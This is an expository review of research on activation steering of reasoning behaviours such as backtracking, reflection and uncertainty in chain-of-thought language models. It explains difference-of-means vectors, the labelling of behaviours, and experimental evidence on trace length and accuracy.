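# Steering reasoning behaviors in chain-of-thought models

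## Reasoning models, their activations and how steering works

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. The chain of thought from one attempt at one problem is called a reasoning trace. In a trace, the model may check earlier steps, express doubt, or drop one approach and start another. A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally. Since 2025, researchers have looked for activation patterns that accompany these behaviors. They have then used activation steering, which means altering the activations while the model writes, to make it switch approaches more or less often, sound more certain, or finish sooner.

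*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) includes a short reasoning trace that contains most of the behaviors this research tries to control. In it, a model solves a riddle about what has cities but no houses, forests but no trees, and rivers but no water. The model first suggests "a city without residential buildings" and notes that this does not quite fit. Then it writes "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities", checks the idea against the forests and rivers, and answers that it is a map.

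The first suggestion is an answer proposal, a sentence stating a candidate answer at which the model could stop. At "Wait", the model backtracks, which means it abandons its current approach or answer and tries another. Reflection is a broader term for any pause to check or reconsider earlier steps, whether or not the approach then changes. These categories are not sharply defined. For example, GPT-4o, which labelled this trace, classed much of the checking as "deduction" and "adding knowledge". Steering experiments try to change whether the model writes "Wait", how tentative its wording is, how long it spends checking and when it commits to an answer.

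### Training a reasoning model

Every reasoning model starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. One way to go on from there is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek set the pattern with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a model called R1-Zero that learned to reason without any worked examples. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. An attempt earned reward for a correct final answer and for placing its reasoning between prescribed markers. The training algorithm then gave attempt i the score

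A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

where r is the list of rewards for that question, and made the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable. An attempt therefore counted as good only relative to the other attempts at the same question.

DeepSeek did not explicitly reward checking or doubt. Yet during training, traces grew longer, accuracy on the 2024 AIME (an American school mathematics competition) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent at one point. DeepSeek describes these behaviors as emergent, but notes in an appendix that the base model had already seen much reasoning text in pretraining, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek built R1 in several stages, alternating fine-tuning on selected examples with reinforcement learning.

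Distillation takes less compute than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples curated with R1. A distilled model learns to predict the next token of a stronger model's trace. It writes "Wait" because the stronger model did, and no reward in this training depended on whether the pause helped. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that the distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6 on AIME 2024, against 47.0 for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly by reinforcement learning.

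Much of the steering literature uses DeepSeek's distilled models, which are small and open and have known base models. Venhoff and colleagues leave open whether their findings carry over to models trained with reinforcement learning, such as QwQ. The model card for *QwQ-32B*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, cites an announcement subtitled "Embracing the Power of Reinforcement Learning". In a clearer case, *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5 base models, with a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise. Their 32-billion-parameter model beat the one DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning from the same base, in a tenth of the training steps.

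Other families mix the two methods, though you can't tell from their names. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the largest Qwen 3 models were first trained on long reasoning traces, with candidate responses generated by QwQ-32B, and then trained with reinforcement learning on only 3,995 checkable problems. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the smaller models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned to reason by distillation from the largest ones, so experiments on Qwen3-8B are done on a distilled model.

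Olmo 3 Think, from the Allen Institute for AI, is similar. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) trained it by supervised fine-tuning, then on pairs of better and worse responses, then by reinforcement learning. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the fine-tuning stage used about 2.3 million traces written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), so the reinforcement learning acted on a model that had already learned to imitate other models' traces. Olmo's advantage is that Ettinger and colleagues released the data and the checkpoint from every stage, plus a variant trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, so anyone can follow a direction in the activations from one stage to the next.

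### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and processes it through a stack of layers in order. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps for each token. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in, so the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

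The additive design makes steering easy. Whatever a layer adds stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it, so a researcher can add a vector at one layer and every later layer can use it. Layers also copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so an edit at one token can affect text generated much later.

### Computing and adding a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction in the residual stream that researchers add or subtract to change a behavior. The usual way to find one is the difference of means:

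v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average activation, at one chosen layer, over the tokens where the behavior occurs, and μ₋ is the average over tokens where it does not. During generation the researcher replaces each activation h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A positive α should increase the behavior, and a negative α should reduce it. Steering doesn't change the model's weights.

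Suppose each activation had only two numbers and a trace had eight tokens. Two tokens belong to backtracking, with activations (4, 9) and (6, 11), so their mean is μ₊ = (5, 10). The other six have activations (0, 8), (2, 8), (1, 7), (1, 9), (0, 7) and (2, 9), so their mean is μ₋ = (1, 8). The steering vector is v = μ₊ − μ₋ = (4, 2). Steering with α = 1 moves an ordinary token's activation from (1, 8) to (5, 10), the backtracking mean. With α = 0.5 it moves halfway, to (3, 9). With α = 5 it moves to (21, 18), far from any activation the model produced without steering.

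The example also shows why the subtraction is needed. The second number is the larger one in the average μ₊ = (5, 10), but it is large for every token, backtracking or not. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) reports that real activations are also offset from zero in a consistent direction. Adding μ₊ without the subtraction would mostly push activations along this shared offset.

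In practice many researchers subtract the average over all text, including the text that shows the behavior. Venhoff and colleagues do this, and so do Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. It sounds like contamination, but it leaves the direction alone. If the behavior makes up a share p of the tokens, the overall average is μ = pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋, and so

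μ₊ − μ = (1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋)

In the toy trace, p is 2/8 and the overall average is (2, 8.5). Subtracting that average from (5, 10) gives (3, 1.5), which is 0.75 times (4, 2), so it has the same direction but three quarters of the length. A larger α compensates for the shorter length. The identity is exact when every token counts equally, but only approximate for Venhoff and colleagues, who average within each trace first. They also rescale every vector to the length of the average activation, which removes the factor 1 − p. Because papers scale their vectors differently, a strength of 1 can change the activations by quite different amounts from one paper to another.

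Steering works the same way when the direction comes from another source, such as a probe (a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations) or a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few learned directions).

### What an experimenter has to choose and measure

Every steering experiment fixes a layer, a set of token positions and a strength. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that the effects of steering depend heavily on the layer, strength, prompts and model.

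To choose the layer for steering, Venhoff and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much adding the vector at each layer would shift the next-token probabilities. They picked the layer with the largest estimated effect, excluding early layers where the vector mainly resembled particular words. For backtracking, this was layer 12 in the distilled Llama-8B and layer 29 in the distilled Qwen-14B. Ward and colleagues found layer 10 to be about the best in the same Llama model.

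The two groups differ more in which token positions they used. Venhoff and colleagues averaged activations over the labelled passage and the token just before it. Ward and colleagues got a stronger vector from tokens 8 to 13 places before the backtracking began, which is usually the start of the previous sentence. Activations at those positions are computed before the word "Wait" appears, so they don't depend on it.

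According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the steering strength must be large enough to override what the model would otherwise have done, but small enough that later layers do not receive activations unlike any they received in training. If the strength is too large, the generated text becomes incoherent.

After steering, experimenters usually measure some mix of behavior frequency, accuracy and the number of tokens. Frequency is the easiest to change and the least informative. Ward and colleagues count the share of words in a trace that are "wait" or "hmm"; Venhoff and colleagues have GPT-4o label the text. A vector can double such a count without changing accuracy, or reduce the number of tokens but cause wrong answers, so a result on one measure is weak evidence about the other two. Venhoff and colleagues also stopped generation at 1,000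 tokens, which is enough to see a behavior become more common but not to see how long a hard problem would have taken. It may be possible to change any of these measures without steering activations, for example by budget forcing, where software inserts "Wait" whenever the model would otherwise stop.

### Correlation, causal effect and natural use

Suppose activations along v are high whenever a trace is about to backtrack. This correlation could arise because hard problems raise both the activation and the amount of backtracking, even if neither affects the other. Experimenters can test whether the activation affects backtracking by adding αv while keeping the problem the same. If backtracking then rises, adding αv caused the increase.

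Researchers still need to show that the effect depends on this particular direction, because other disturbances might produce it too. Ward and colleagues compared their vector with several alternatives and found that random noise alone made "Wait" noticeably more common, though less so than the vector did. A steering result without a random control of comparable size is hard to interpret.

Even a well-controlled steering experiment shows only what can change a behavior, which may not be what normally causes it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call a working steering vector a control handle. It may blend several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and it may act through a route the model does not ordinarily use. They annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read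 as going beyond what the method had established.

Ward and colleagues found a direction that reliably induces backtracking when added to a model's activations. In unsteered traces, however, the direction was also present in a lot of ordinary text where the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. They conclude that the direction is at most one component of the mechanism behind backtracking.

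The size of the steering vector is another reason for caution. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave two models prompts whose worked examples had scrambled answers, then steered them back toward the intended task, which was past-tense conversion for one and Spanish translation for the other. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural difference between a scrambled prompt and an intact one. When scaled down to the length of that difference, they achieved less than 2% of the reference effect. These were not reasoning models, and the study tested only one hand-picked task and layer per model, so the numbers do not transfer to backtracking, but the concern does. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push activations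 outside their natural range, which can be harmless but can also activate circuits that are normally inactive.

Stronger evidence comes from a model that Shih and colleagues also fine-tuned to track a hidden state through a series of moves, writing down each state as it went. They then edited the activation at one written state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits. When they swapped the upcoming move, the result changed to match. Later computation therefore used the edited value as the state it represented, which meets the definition of natural use.

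Backtracking has no such known rule, so researchers have to rely on less direct evidence: whether removing the direction from an unsteered trace stops the behavior, whether adding the direction at a natural size is enough to cause it, and whether adding other directions of the same length fails to do so.

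## What counts of behaviors in reasoning traces show

Researchers chose which behaviors to steer by comparing the traces of reasoning models with the answers of ordinary models. Venhoff and colleagues first read 100 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o. GPT-4o mostly followed a single line of reasoning, while R1 tried several approaches, expressed doubt about them and returned to earlier steps. The researchers drew up six labels from this comparison, and GPT-4o then split each trace into passages and labelled them. The examples here come from the riddle about cities without houses.

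| Label | What the passage does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initializing | Restates the task and gives first thoughts | "Okay, so I came across this riddle." |
| Deduction | Draws a conclusion within the current approach | "A map fits this description" |
| Adding knowledge | Recalls facts | "Forests are made of trees" |
| Example testing | Tries out an example or scenario | "Maybe it's a city without residential buildings" |
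| Uncertainty estimation | States doubt | "That might be a stretch, though." |
| Backtracking | Changes the approach | "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities" |

Venhoff and colleagues gave 100 varied tasks to five distilled models and five ordinary models of similar sizes. The distilled models wrote 27.6 sentences on average, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary models. They spent a larger share of those sentences on backtracking, uncertainty and example testing, and a smaller share on recalled facts. Initializing and deduction took up similar shares in both groups, so the researchers did not try to steer them. The 1,000-token limit on responses probably cut the distilled models short more often, so the real difference in length is probably larger.

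*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger count, in which GPT-4o labeled 15,282 responses from 15 open models on six benchmarks. Reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21 to 55% of responses, compared with 3 to 15% for the comparison models, and acknowledged uncertainty in 25 to 85%, compared with 4 to 28%. How often the two groups planned hardly differed on the math and general-knowledge benchmarks.

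Finished models differ in more than their reasoning training, so these comparisons can't isolate its effect. Nyandwi and colleagues came closer to isolating it by comparing two Olmo 3 checkpoints fine-tuned from the same 7-billion-parameter base, one as a reasoning model and the other as an ordinary assistant. The reasoning checkpoint corrected itself in 34.5% of responses and the assistant checkpoint in 1.0%. Neither had yet gone through reinforcement learning, so imitating reasoning traces seems to be enough to produce self-correction.

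### Keywords, model judges and human readers

Labelling thousands of traces by hand is slow, so researchers use word lists or another language model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used a word list. They cut each trace at blank lines into "thoughts" and sorted these into three types:

- A transition starts with "Alternatively" or contains a phrase such as "another approach".
- A reflection starts with "Wait" or contains a phrase such as "verify", "hold on" or "let me check".
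- Execution is everything else, meaning ordinary step-by-step work.

The same word can count as different behaviors in different papers. GPT-4o labelled the riddle's "Wait" sentence as backtracking, and Ward and colleagues also treat "wait" as a sign of backtracking. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the sentence would count as reflection. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) uses nearly the same word list as Chen and colleagues but calls the "Alternatively" group backtracking. Backtracking rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the definitions match.

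Word lists also miscount behaviors. *ReflCtrl* (2025) compared a word list with a model judge on 1,000 traces from the distilled Llama-8B model. The list missed reflections that used unlisted wording and re-checking that wasn't marked by any particular phrase. It also counted a new reflection each time a keyword recurred within the same one.

A model judge can recognize unlisted wording, and it usually agrees with people. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, had Llama 4 Maverick label each chunk of a trace as progress or review, and it matched human labels 90% of the time. Percentages like this can flatter a judge, though. If 5 sentences in 100 backtrack and a judge never marks any, it agrees with a human on 95% of sentences but has found nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

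κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance given how often each labeller uses each label. The useless judge scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) found a kappa of 0.712 between human annotators and a model judge on whether a trace contained any backtracking. Counting backtracks is harder, because four suggestions in a row could be four backtracks, one or none. Even so, two annotators ranked 20 shared traces by amount of backtracking with a rank correlation of 0.91. Model judges can disagree with each other more than that. Nyandwi and colleagues compared GPT-4o with three other judges and found kappas of 0.53 to 0.82 for self-correction and 0.51 to 0.59 for hypothesis testing.

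Errors of this size can't explain a difference between 1.0% and 34.5%. They matter more when the difference is small or when a judge's mistakes depend on whether the answer was right.

### Why wrong answers have longer traces

Chen and colleagues used their three types of thought to compare right and wrong answers. They ran DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, competition problems graded from 1 (easiest) to 5. As difficulty rose, the average correct response grew from 1,534 to 3,323 tokens. Among problems of the same grade, wrong answers contained many more thoughts of every type. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the excess to reflections and transitions, because several execution steps usually follow each one. They suggest that the extra thoughts may cause errors, which would be a reason to steer the model away from them.

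The counts alone can't show that longer traces cause wrong answers. Hard problems produce both long traces and wrong answers, so the two would go together even if length did no harm. Suppose a model attempts an easy problem ten times and gets nine right, then attempts a hard problem ten times and gets two right. Right and wrong attempts alike average 1,000 tokens on the easy problem and 5,000 on the hard one. Over all 20 attempts, correct answers average about 1,700 tokens and wrong ones about 4,600, even though length was unrelated to success on either problem.

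*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that wrong answers had longer traces on three math benchmarks, and that traces on MATH-500 got longer as difficulty increased. Dividing the count of each behavior by trace length doesn't remove the effect of difficulty, because the density of some behaviors changes too. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), hypotheses took up a larger share of the trace as problems became harder.

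Chen and colleagues compared problems of the same grade, but this only partly controls for difficulty, since two grade-5 problems may not be equally hard for the model. They also describe loops in which the model keeps rechecking until it runs out of tokens, and some long wrong traces may be such loops. Their model scored 67.0% when it always wrote the most probable token, which makes repetition more likely, and 79.9% when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities.

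### Comparing attempts at the same problem

A better test compares several attempts at one problem. Feng and colleagues sampled 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models, on 300 competition math questions and 198 graduate-level science questions. For attempt j at question i, let L_ij be its length and c_ij its correctness (1 or 0). They subtracted the averages for that question and correlated what remained:

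corr(L_ij − L̄_i, c_ij − c̄_i)

In the example with two problems, this correlation is zero. In the real traces it was negative for most models, so shorter attempts were more often correct, especially on the harder math questions. Attempts with a smaller share of review text also tended to be more accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception on math, where more review went with higher accuracy.

Traces may be too short as well as too long, which a single correlation between length and accuracy can hide. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared each attempt's length with that of correct attempts at the same question. On questions the model sometimes solved, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average correct length and declined as attempts got shorter or longer than that. Length made little difference on easy questions or the hardest ones.

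Nyandwi and colleagues ran a similar comparison for individual behaviors, with eight attempts by Qwen3-4B, used as a reasoning model, at each of 250 MATH-500 problems. Across all their language models and benchmarks, responses that acknowledged uncertainty were 13.9 percentage points less accurate than those that didn't. When they compared Qwen3-4B's attempts at the same problem, the difference was about zero. The two results come from different samples, but they suggest that the gap arose largely because models express doubt more often on harder problems.

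By contrast, attempts that contained self-correction were 27 points more accurate than attempts at the same problem without it. This can be consistent with Feng and colleagues' result on review, because fixing one mistake can help even if long stretches of checking don't. Nyandwi and colleagues recorded whether the model revised anything, while Feng and colleagues measured how much of the trace went on checking and restating. Nyandwi and colleagues also showed GPT-4o the correct answer while it labelled the attempts, so it may have been more likely to label a revision as a correction when the attempt ended well.

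Even comparing attempts at the same problem doesn't establish causation, because an early wrong turn can make a trace both longer and more likely to fail. To test for causation, Feng and colleagues edited traces that had ended in wrong answers. They cut each trace off just after an abandoned branch of reasoning and had the model continue eight times, then repeated this with the abandoned branch deleted. Deleting the last abandoned branch raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 9.7% to 23.8% and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B from 16.5% to 27.3%. Deleting the first one raised each model's accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

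This is good evidence that a failed attempt left in the text can make the model's later reasoning worse. But Feng and colleagues edited only traces that had failed, so the branches they deleted were more likely to be harmful. In a successful trace, an abandoned attempt may have ruled something out. They also removed particular passages after the model had written them, which is different from making the model reflect less throughout.

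### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. In one, the prompt states that the model has an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probability statements or Python code, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. In their natural setup, they sampled five responses per question, ranked them by length and averaged the accuracy at each rank. In their controlled setup, they varied how much reasoning the prompt asked for.

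When questions contained five mathematical distractors, R1's accuracy in the natural setup fell from 70% for the shortest responses to 30% for the longest, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both setups. But OpenAI's o3 improved when prompted to reason for longer about the questions with Python distractors, and models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks however long they reasoned.

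Both setups compare lengths on the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the drops in accuracy. But in the natural setup, a response may be long because the model was already confused. The controlled setup is closer to a true experiment on length, and its results were less consistent. For example, it did not reproduce R1's drop on the mathematical distractors. On logic-grid puzzles, Claude Opus 4, o3 and R1 all became less accurate with length in the natural setup, but only R1 clearly did in the controlled one. Gema and colleagues suggest that models overthink more when they choose their own length. The difference would also arise if length were partly a symptom of confusion. But the prompts changed reasoning length only modestly, so the controlled setup may have been too weak to show the full effect.

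Newer work finds that the effect of length depends on the task and the model. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the ranking of five responses by length. Without distractors, longer reasoning was less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others. With distractors, it was less accurate for every model and benchmark. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that only some training methods produce models that can sustain long traces and benefit from them on hard problems.

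*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted MATH-500 responses into ten groups by length. Accuracy fell with length for DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled model, and less strongly for QwQ-32B. Accuracy for Qwen3-30B-Thinking barely changed with length. It got 84.4% correct in the longest group, a few points below its best group. The groups mix easy and hard problems, so difficulty may account for some of the decline.

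### How often models repeat an answer

Long traces can also be wasteful even when they aren't wrong. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) counted how often models propose an answer before they stop. They sampled four traces per question from three 32-billion-parameter models on five math, science and general-knowledge benchmarks. Most traces contained only one distinct answer, which the model proposed repeatedly.

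| Model | Traces with one distinct answer | Average proposals in those traces |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 84.4% | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.3% | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 87.6% | 4.7 |

Cheng and colleagues count a sentence as an answer proposal only if the model arrives at an answer in it, not if it guesses or checks one. "Therefore, I think the answer is X" counts, but "Maybe the answer is X" doesn't. The riddle trace's tentative suggestion of a city without residential buildings doesn't count either. For math problems, a model judge first listed every distinct answer in the trace. Software then tagged each sentence containing one of those answers, and the judge picked the tagged sentences that settled on an answer. For multiple-choice questions, software found the option letters directly. The researchers checked by hand any trace in which the judge had not picked the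 last candidate.

The researchers tested the judge against 60 Olmo traces they had labelled themselves. On math, 91% of the sentences it picked were real proposals, and it found 79% of the proposals they had marked. On multiple choice, the figures were 87% and 91%. They had used the same 60 traces to refine the judge's instructions, so it may do worse on other traces. Since it missed about a fifth of the proposals on math, the true number of repeats there is probably higher than reported.

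Problem difficulty doesn't explain all the repetition. In traces with only one distinct answer, the distilled model proposed that answer an average of 6.2 times on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 4.7 times on the 2026 AIME. Olmo averaged 8.6 times on GSM8K and 9.7 on the AIME.

Reasoning after the first proposal is not necessarily redundant in a trace with one distinct answer. The model may have weighed other answers tentatively, which the definition leaves out, and the repeated answer may be wrong. Cheng and colleagues also excluded traces that never reached an answer, which would include the worst loops. Stopping at the first proposal wouldn't change the answer in the single-answer traces. In the other 11 to 16%, it could lose a correction or prevent a mistake, and the counts can't be used to tell which is more common.

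## Steering experiments on backtracking, reflection and example testing

In steering experiments, researchers count how often a model shows a behavior with and without a steering vector. Venhoff and colleagues did this in three of DeepSeek's distilled models (Qwen-1.5B, Llama-8B and Qwen-14B) for four of their six behavior labels: backtracking, uncertainty estimation, example testing and adding knowledge.

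### Finding a vector and a layer

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks in ten categories, ranging from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. The distilled models answered the tasks, and GPT-4o labelled the traces. As described earlier, the averages covered each labelled passage (up to ten tokens) and the token just before it. That earlier token may carry whatever leads the model to backtrack. The passage itself often includes the word "Wait", so the average also reflects that the model has already written it.

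The difference of means gave one candidate vector per behavior at every layer. The direct way to choose between layers is activation patching: change the activation at one place, run the rest of the model, and measure how much its output changes. That takes a separate run for every layer and passage. Venhoff and colleagues' gradient method, called attribution patching, is a cheaper approximation. It computes the gradient g, which lists how fast some measure L of the output changes as each number in the activation rises. A single backward pass through the model gives the gradients at all layers. The estimated effect of adding a vector u is then

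ΔL ≈ u · g = u₁g₁ + u₂g₂ + …

For the toy steering vector (4, 2) from earlier, a gradient of (0.3, −0.1) at one layer gives an estimate of 4 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.0. A gradient of (0.05, 0.1) at another layer gives 0.4, so the first layer looks like the better place to steer. Venhoff and colleagues averaged the absolute value of this estimate over all the passages with a given label. The scores peaked in the middle layers. To steer example testing, they chose layer 12 in Llama-8B, 15 in Qwen-1.5B and 29 in Qwen-14B. Each is either the layer they chose for backtracking in that model or within two layers of it.

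The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the edit. This is safest for small edits, but these vectors were as long as the average activation. Venhoff and colleagues also describe L as KL divergence, a measure of how far the edited next-token probabilities are from the unedited ones. That divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is also zero, and they must have differentiated something slightly different. Neither problem undermines the steering results, because they used the scores only to choose where to steer.

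### What steering changed

Venhoff and colleagues then steered the models on 50 new tasks and had GPT-4o label the results. Adding the backtracking vector increased the share of tokens in which the models changed approach, and subtracting it reduced that share. The vectors for uncertainty and example testing worked the same way, and the effects were consistent across models.

In one example of steering for adding knowledge, Qwen-14B calculates the chance of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. Without steering, the model writes that a deck has 52 cards and 13 hearts. With the vector added, it sets up the same calculation but also writes that there are four suits and that combinations matter when cards are dealt without replacement.

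Venhoff and colleagues also measured how much the vectors overlap, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They left example testing out of this comparison. Most pairs scored low, but backtracking and uncertainty had a moderate positive similarity, so adding one vector also pushes the activations partly in the direction of the other. They nevertheless conclude that the two are fundamentally different mechanisms. To establish that, one would want to see that steering with one vector doesn't change how often the other behavior occurs.

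I trust the direction of these effects more than their size or meaning. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so each task gave one trace per setting. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a small push can switch the choice to "Wait" and change everything after it, and a single trace doesn't show how close the probabilities were. GPT-4o also supplied the labels used both to build the vectors and to judge them. If it tends to treat "Wait" as backtracking, a vector that mostly produces the word would look like a success. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o made errors in both directions. They measured how often each behavior occurred but not whether the answers were right, and they report no comparison with random vectors of the same length. That comparison matters because Ward and colleagues found that noise alone makes "Wait" more common.

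An average over 50 tasks may also hide tasks on which steering had no effect or the opposite effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports this kind of variation in Llama 2 7B Chat, which is not a reasoning model, on 36 datasets about an assistant's behavior and personality. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences used to compute the vector pointed in similar directions.

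### Does a keyword mark a real decision?

Reasoning traces may be poor material by that standard. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) started from the keyword method in *SEAL*. This method marked 541 paragraphs as reflections or transitions in the distilled Qwen-1.5B model's traces for 100 math problems. They cut the trace at the boundary before each marked paragraph and had the model continue ten times. A boundary's stability score is the share of those continuations in which the behavior reappeared.

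In 292 cases (54%), it never did. Only 36 boundaries (6.7%) scored 0.8 or higher, and the average was 0.167. Zhuang and colleagues explain why this could spoil a steering vector by treating the activation at a boundary as a sum:

h = zδ + μ + ε

Here δ is the target direction, μ depends on the problem, ε is noise, and z is 1 if the model is committed to the behavior and 0 if it isn't. If z is 1 with probability p, and subtracting ordinary paragraphs cancels μ, the average contains pδ plus leftover noise. With p = 0.167, that is only a sixth of δ. Rescaling the vector doesn't help, because it enlarges the noise as well.

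The stability filter keeps only boundaries that score at least 0.8. Their average p is about 0.9, which gives 5.4 times as much signal as using all the boundaries. The true advantage should be smaller, because noise averages out less over 36 examples than over 541. If the noise is independent across boundaries, it is about 3.9 times as large, so the signal-to-noise ratio is only about 1.4 times as high. This trade-off would explain why a stricter threshold of 0.9 worked less well.

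Zhuang and colleagues also tried to remove information about the particular problem, a step they call content projection. They ran the model on the questions alone and found the four perpendicular directions, q₁ to q₄, along which its activations varied most. They then subtracted the steering vector's component along each one:

d′ = d − (d·q₁)q₁ − (d·q₂)q₂ − (d·q₃)q₃ − (d·q₄)q₄

They subtracted the resulting vectors during generation, to reduce reflection, and measured accuracy on MATH-500.

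| Vector subtracted | Accuracy, 1,024-token limit | Accuracy, 4,096-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 60.8% |
| All keyword boundaries | 42.6% | 73.4% |
| With content projection | 44.2% | – |
| With stability filter | 49.6% | – |
| With both | 50.4% | 78.4% |

The filter accounts for most of the improvement over the plain keyword vector. Using fewer examples doesn't explain it, since five vectors built from random sets of 36 boundaries averaged 42.5%. But the token limits make steering look more effective than it is. The unsteered model gained over 40 points just from a higher limit, so much of the benefit of steering probably came from finishing within the limit.

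I also don't think the stability scores show that 93% of the keyword matches were spurious. A low score means the model could easily have continued differently, but the reflection it did write may still have been meaningful. There is better evidence that stable boundaries make better examples. A probe separated them from ordinary paragraphs with an average confidence of 0.94, compared with 0.72 for the least stable ones.

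### Where to measure and where to steer

Other experiments change where in the model, and at which tokens, the steering happens. *ReflCtrl* steers the outputs of a layer's attention, which copies information from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. CREST, the method in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), steers individual attention heads, the separate units that make up attention. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (Chang, Lee and Wu, 2025) steers at a single token in two small non-reasoning models.

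| Experiment | Activations measured | Activations changed |
|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | One layer, over a labelled passage and the token before it | Same layer, during generation |
| Zhuang and colleagues | One layer, at the first token of a paragraph | Same layer, at paragraph boundaries |
| *ReflCtrl* | Attention and feed-forward outputs, at the first token of a paragraph | Same outputs in all but the first and last six layers, at the first token of each new paragraph |
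| Zhang and colleagues | Each attention head, at the break that ends a paragraph | Selected heads, at each paragraph break |
| Chang and colleagues | One layer, at a word appended to the prompt | Same position, once |

Steering only at paragraph starts has a practical advantage. When the researchers behind *ReflCtrl* steered every token of the distilled Llama-8B model, accuracy on GSM8K fell sharply at strengths below −0.2 or above +0.3. With steering only at paragraph starts, accuracy stayed close to normal over a much wider range. Each altered activation feeds into later ones, so changing fewer of them leaves less room for errors to build up. The results on GSM8K were:

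| Model | Strength −0.96 | Unsteered | Strength +0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama-8B | 88.3%, 821 tokens | 90.1%, 1,596 tokens | 90.3%, 3,577 tokens |
| Distilled Qwen-14B | 95.1%, 748 tokens | 95.2%, 1,316 tokens | 94.8%, 3,746 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 96.4%, 1,007 tokens | 96.5%, 1,489 tokens | 96.4%, 2,257 tokens |

Accuracy fell more on harder problems. On MATH-500, suppressing reflection at the same strength reduced Llama-8B's accuracy from 86.0% to 82.1%. The loss was largest, at 6.8 points, on the 41 problems that the model normally got right 50 to 80% of the time. Accuracy barely changed on the problems it usually failed. So some of the reflection was useful, mainly on problems the model could solve but not reliably.

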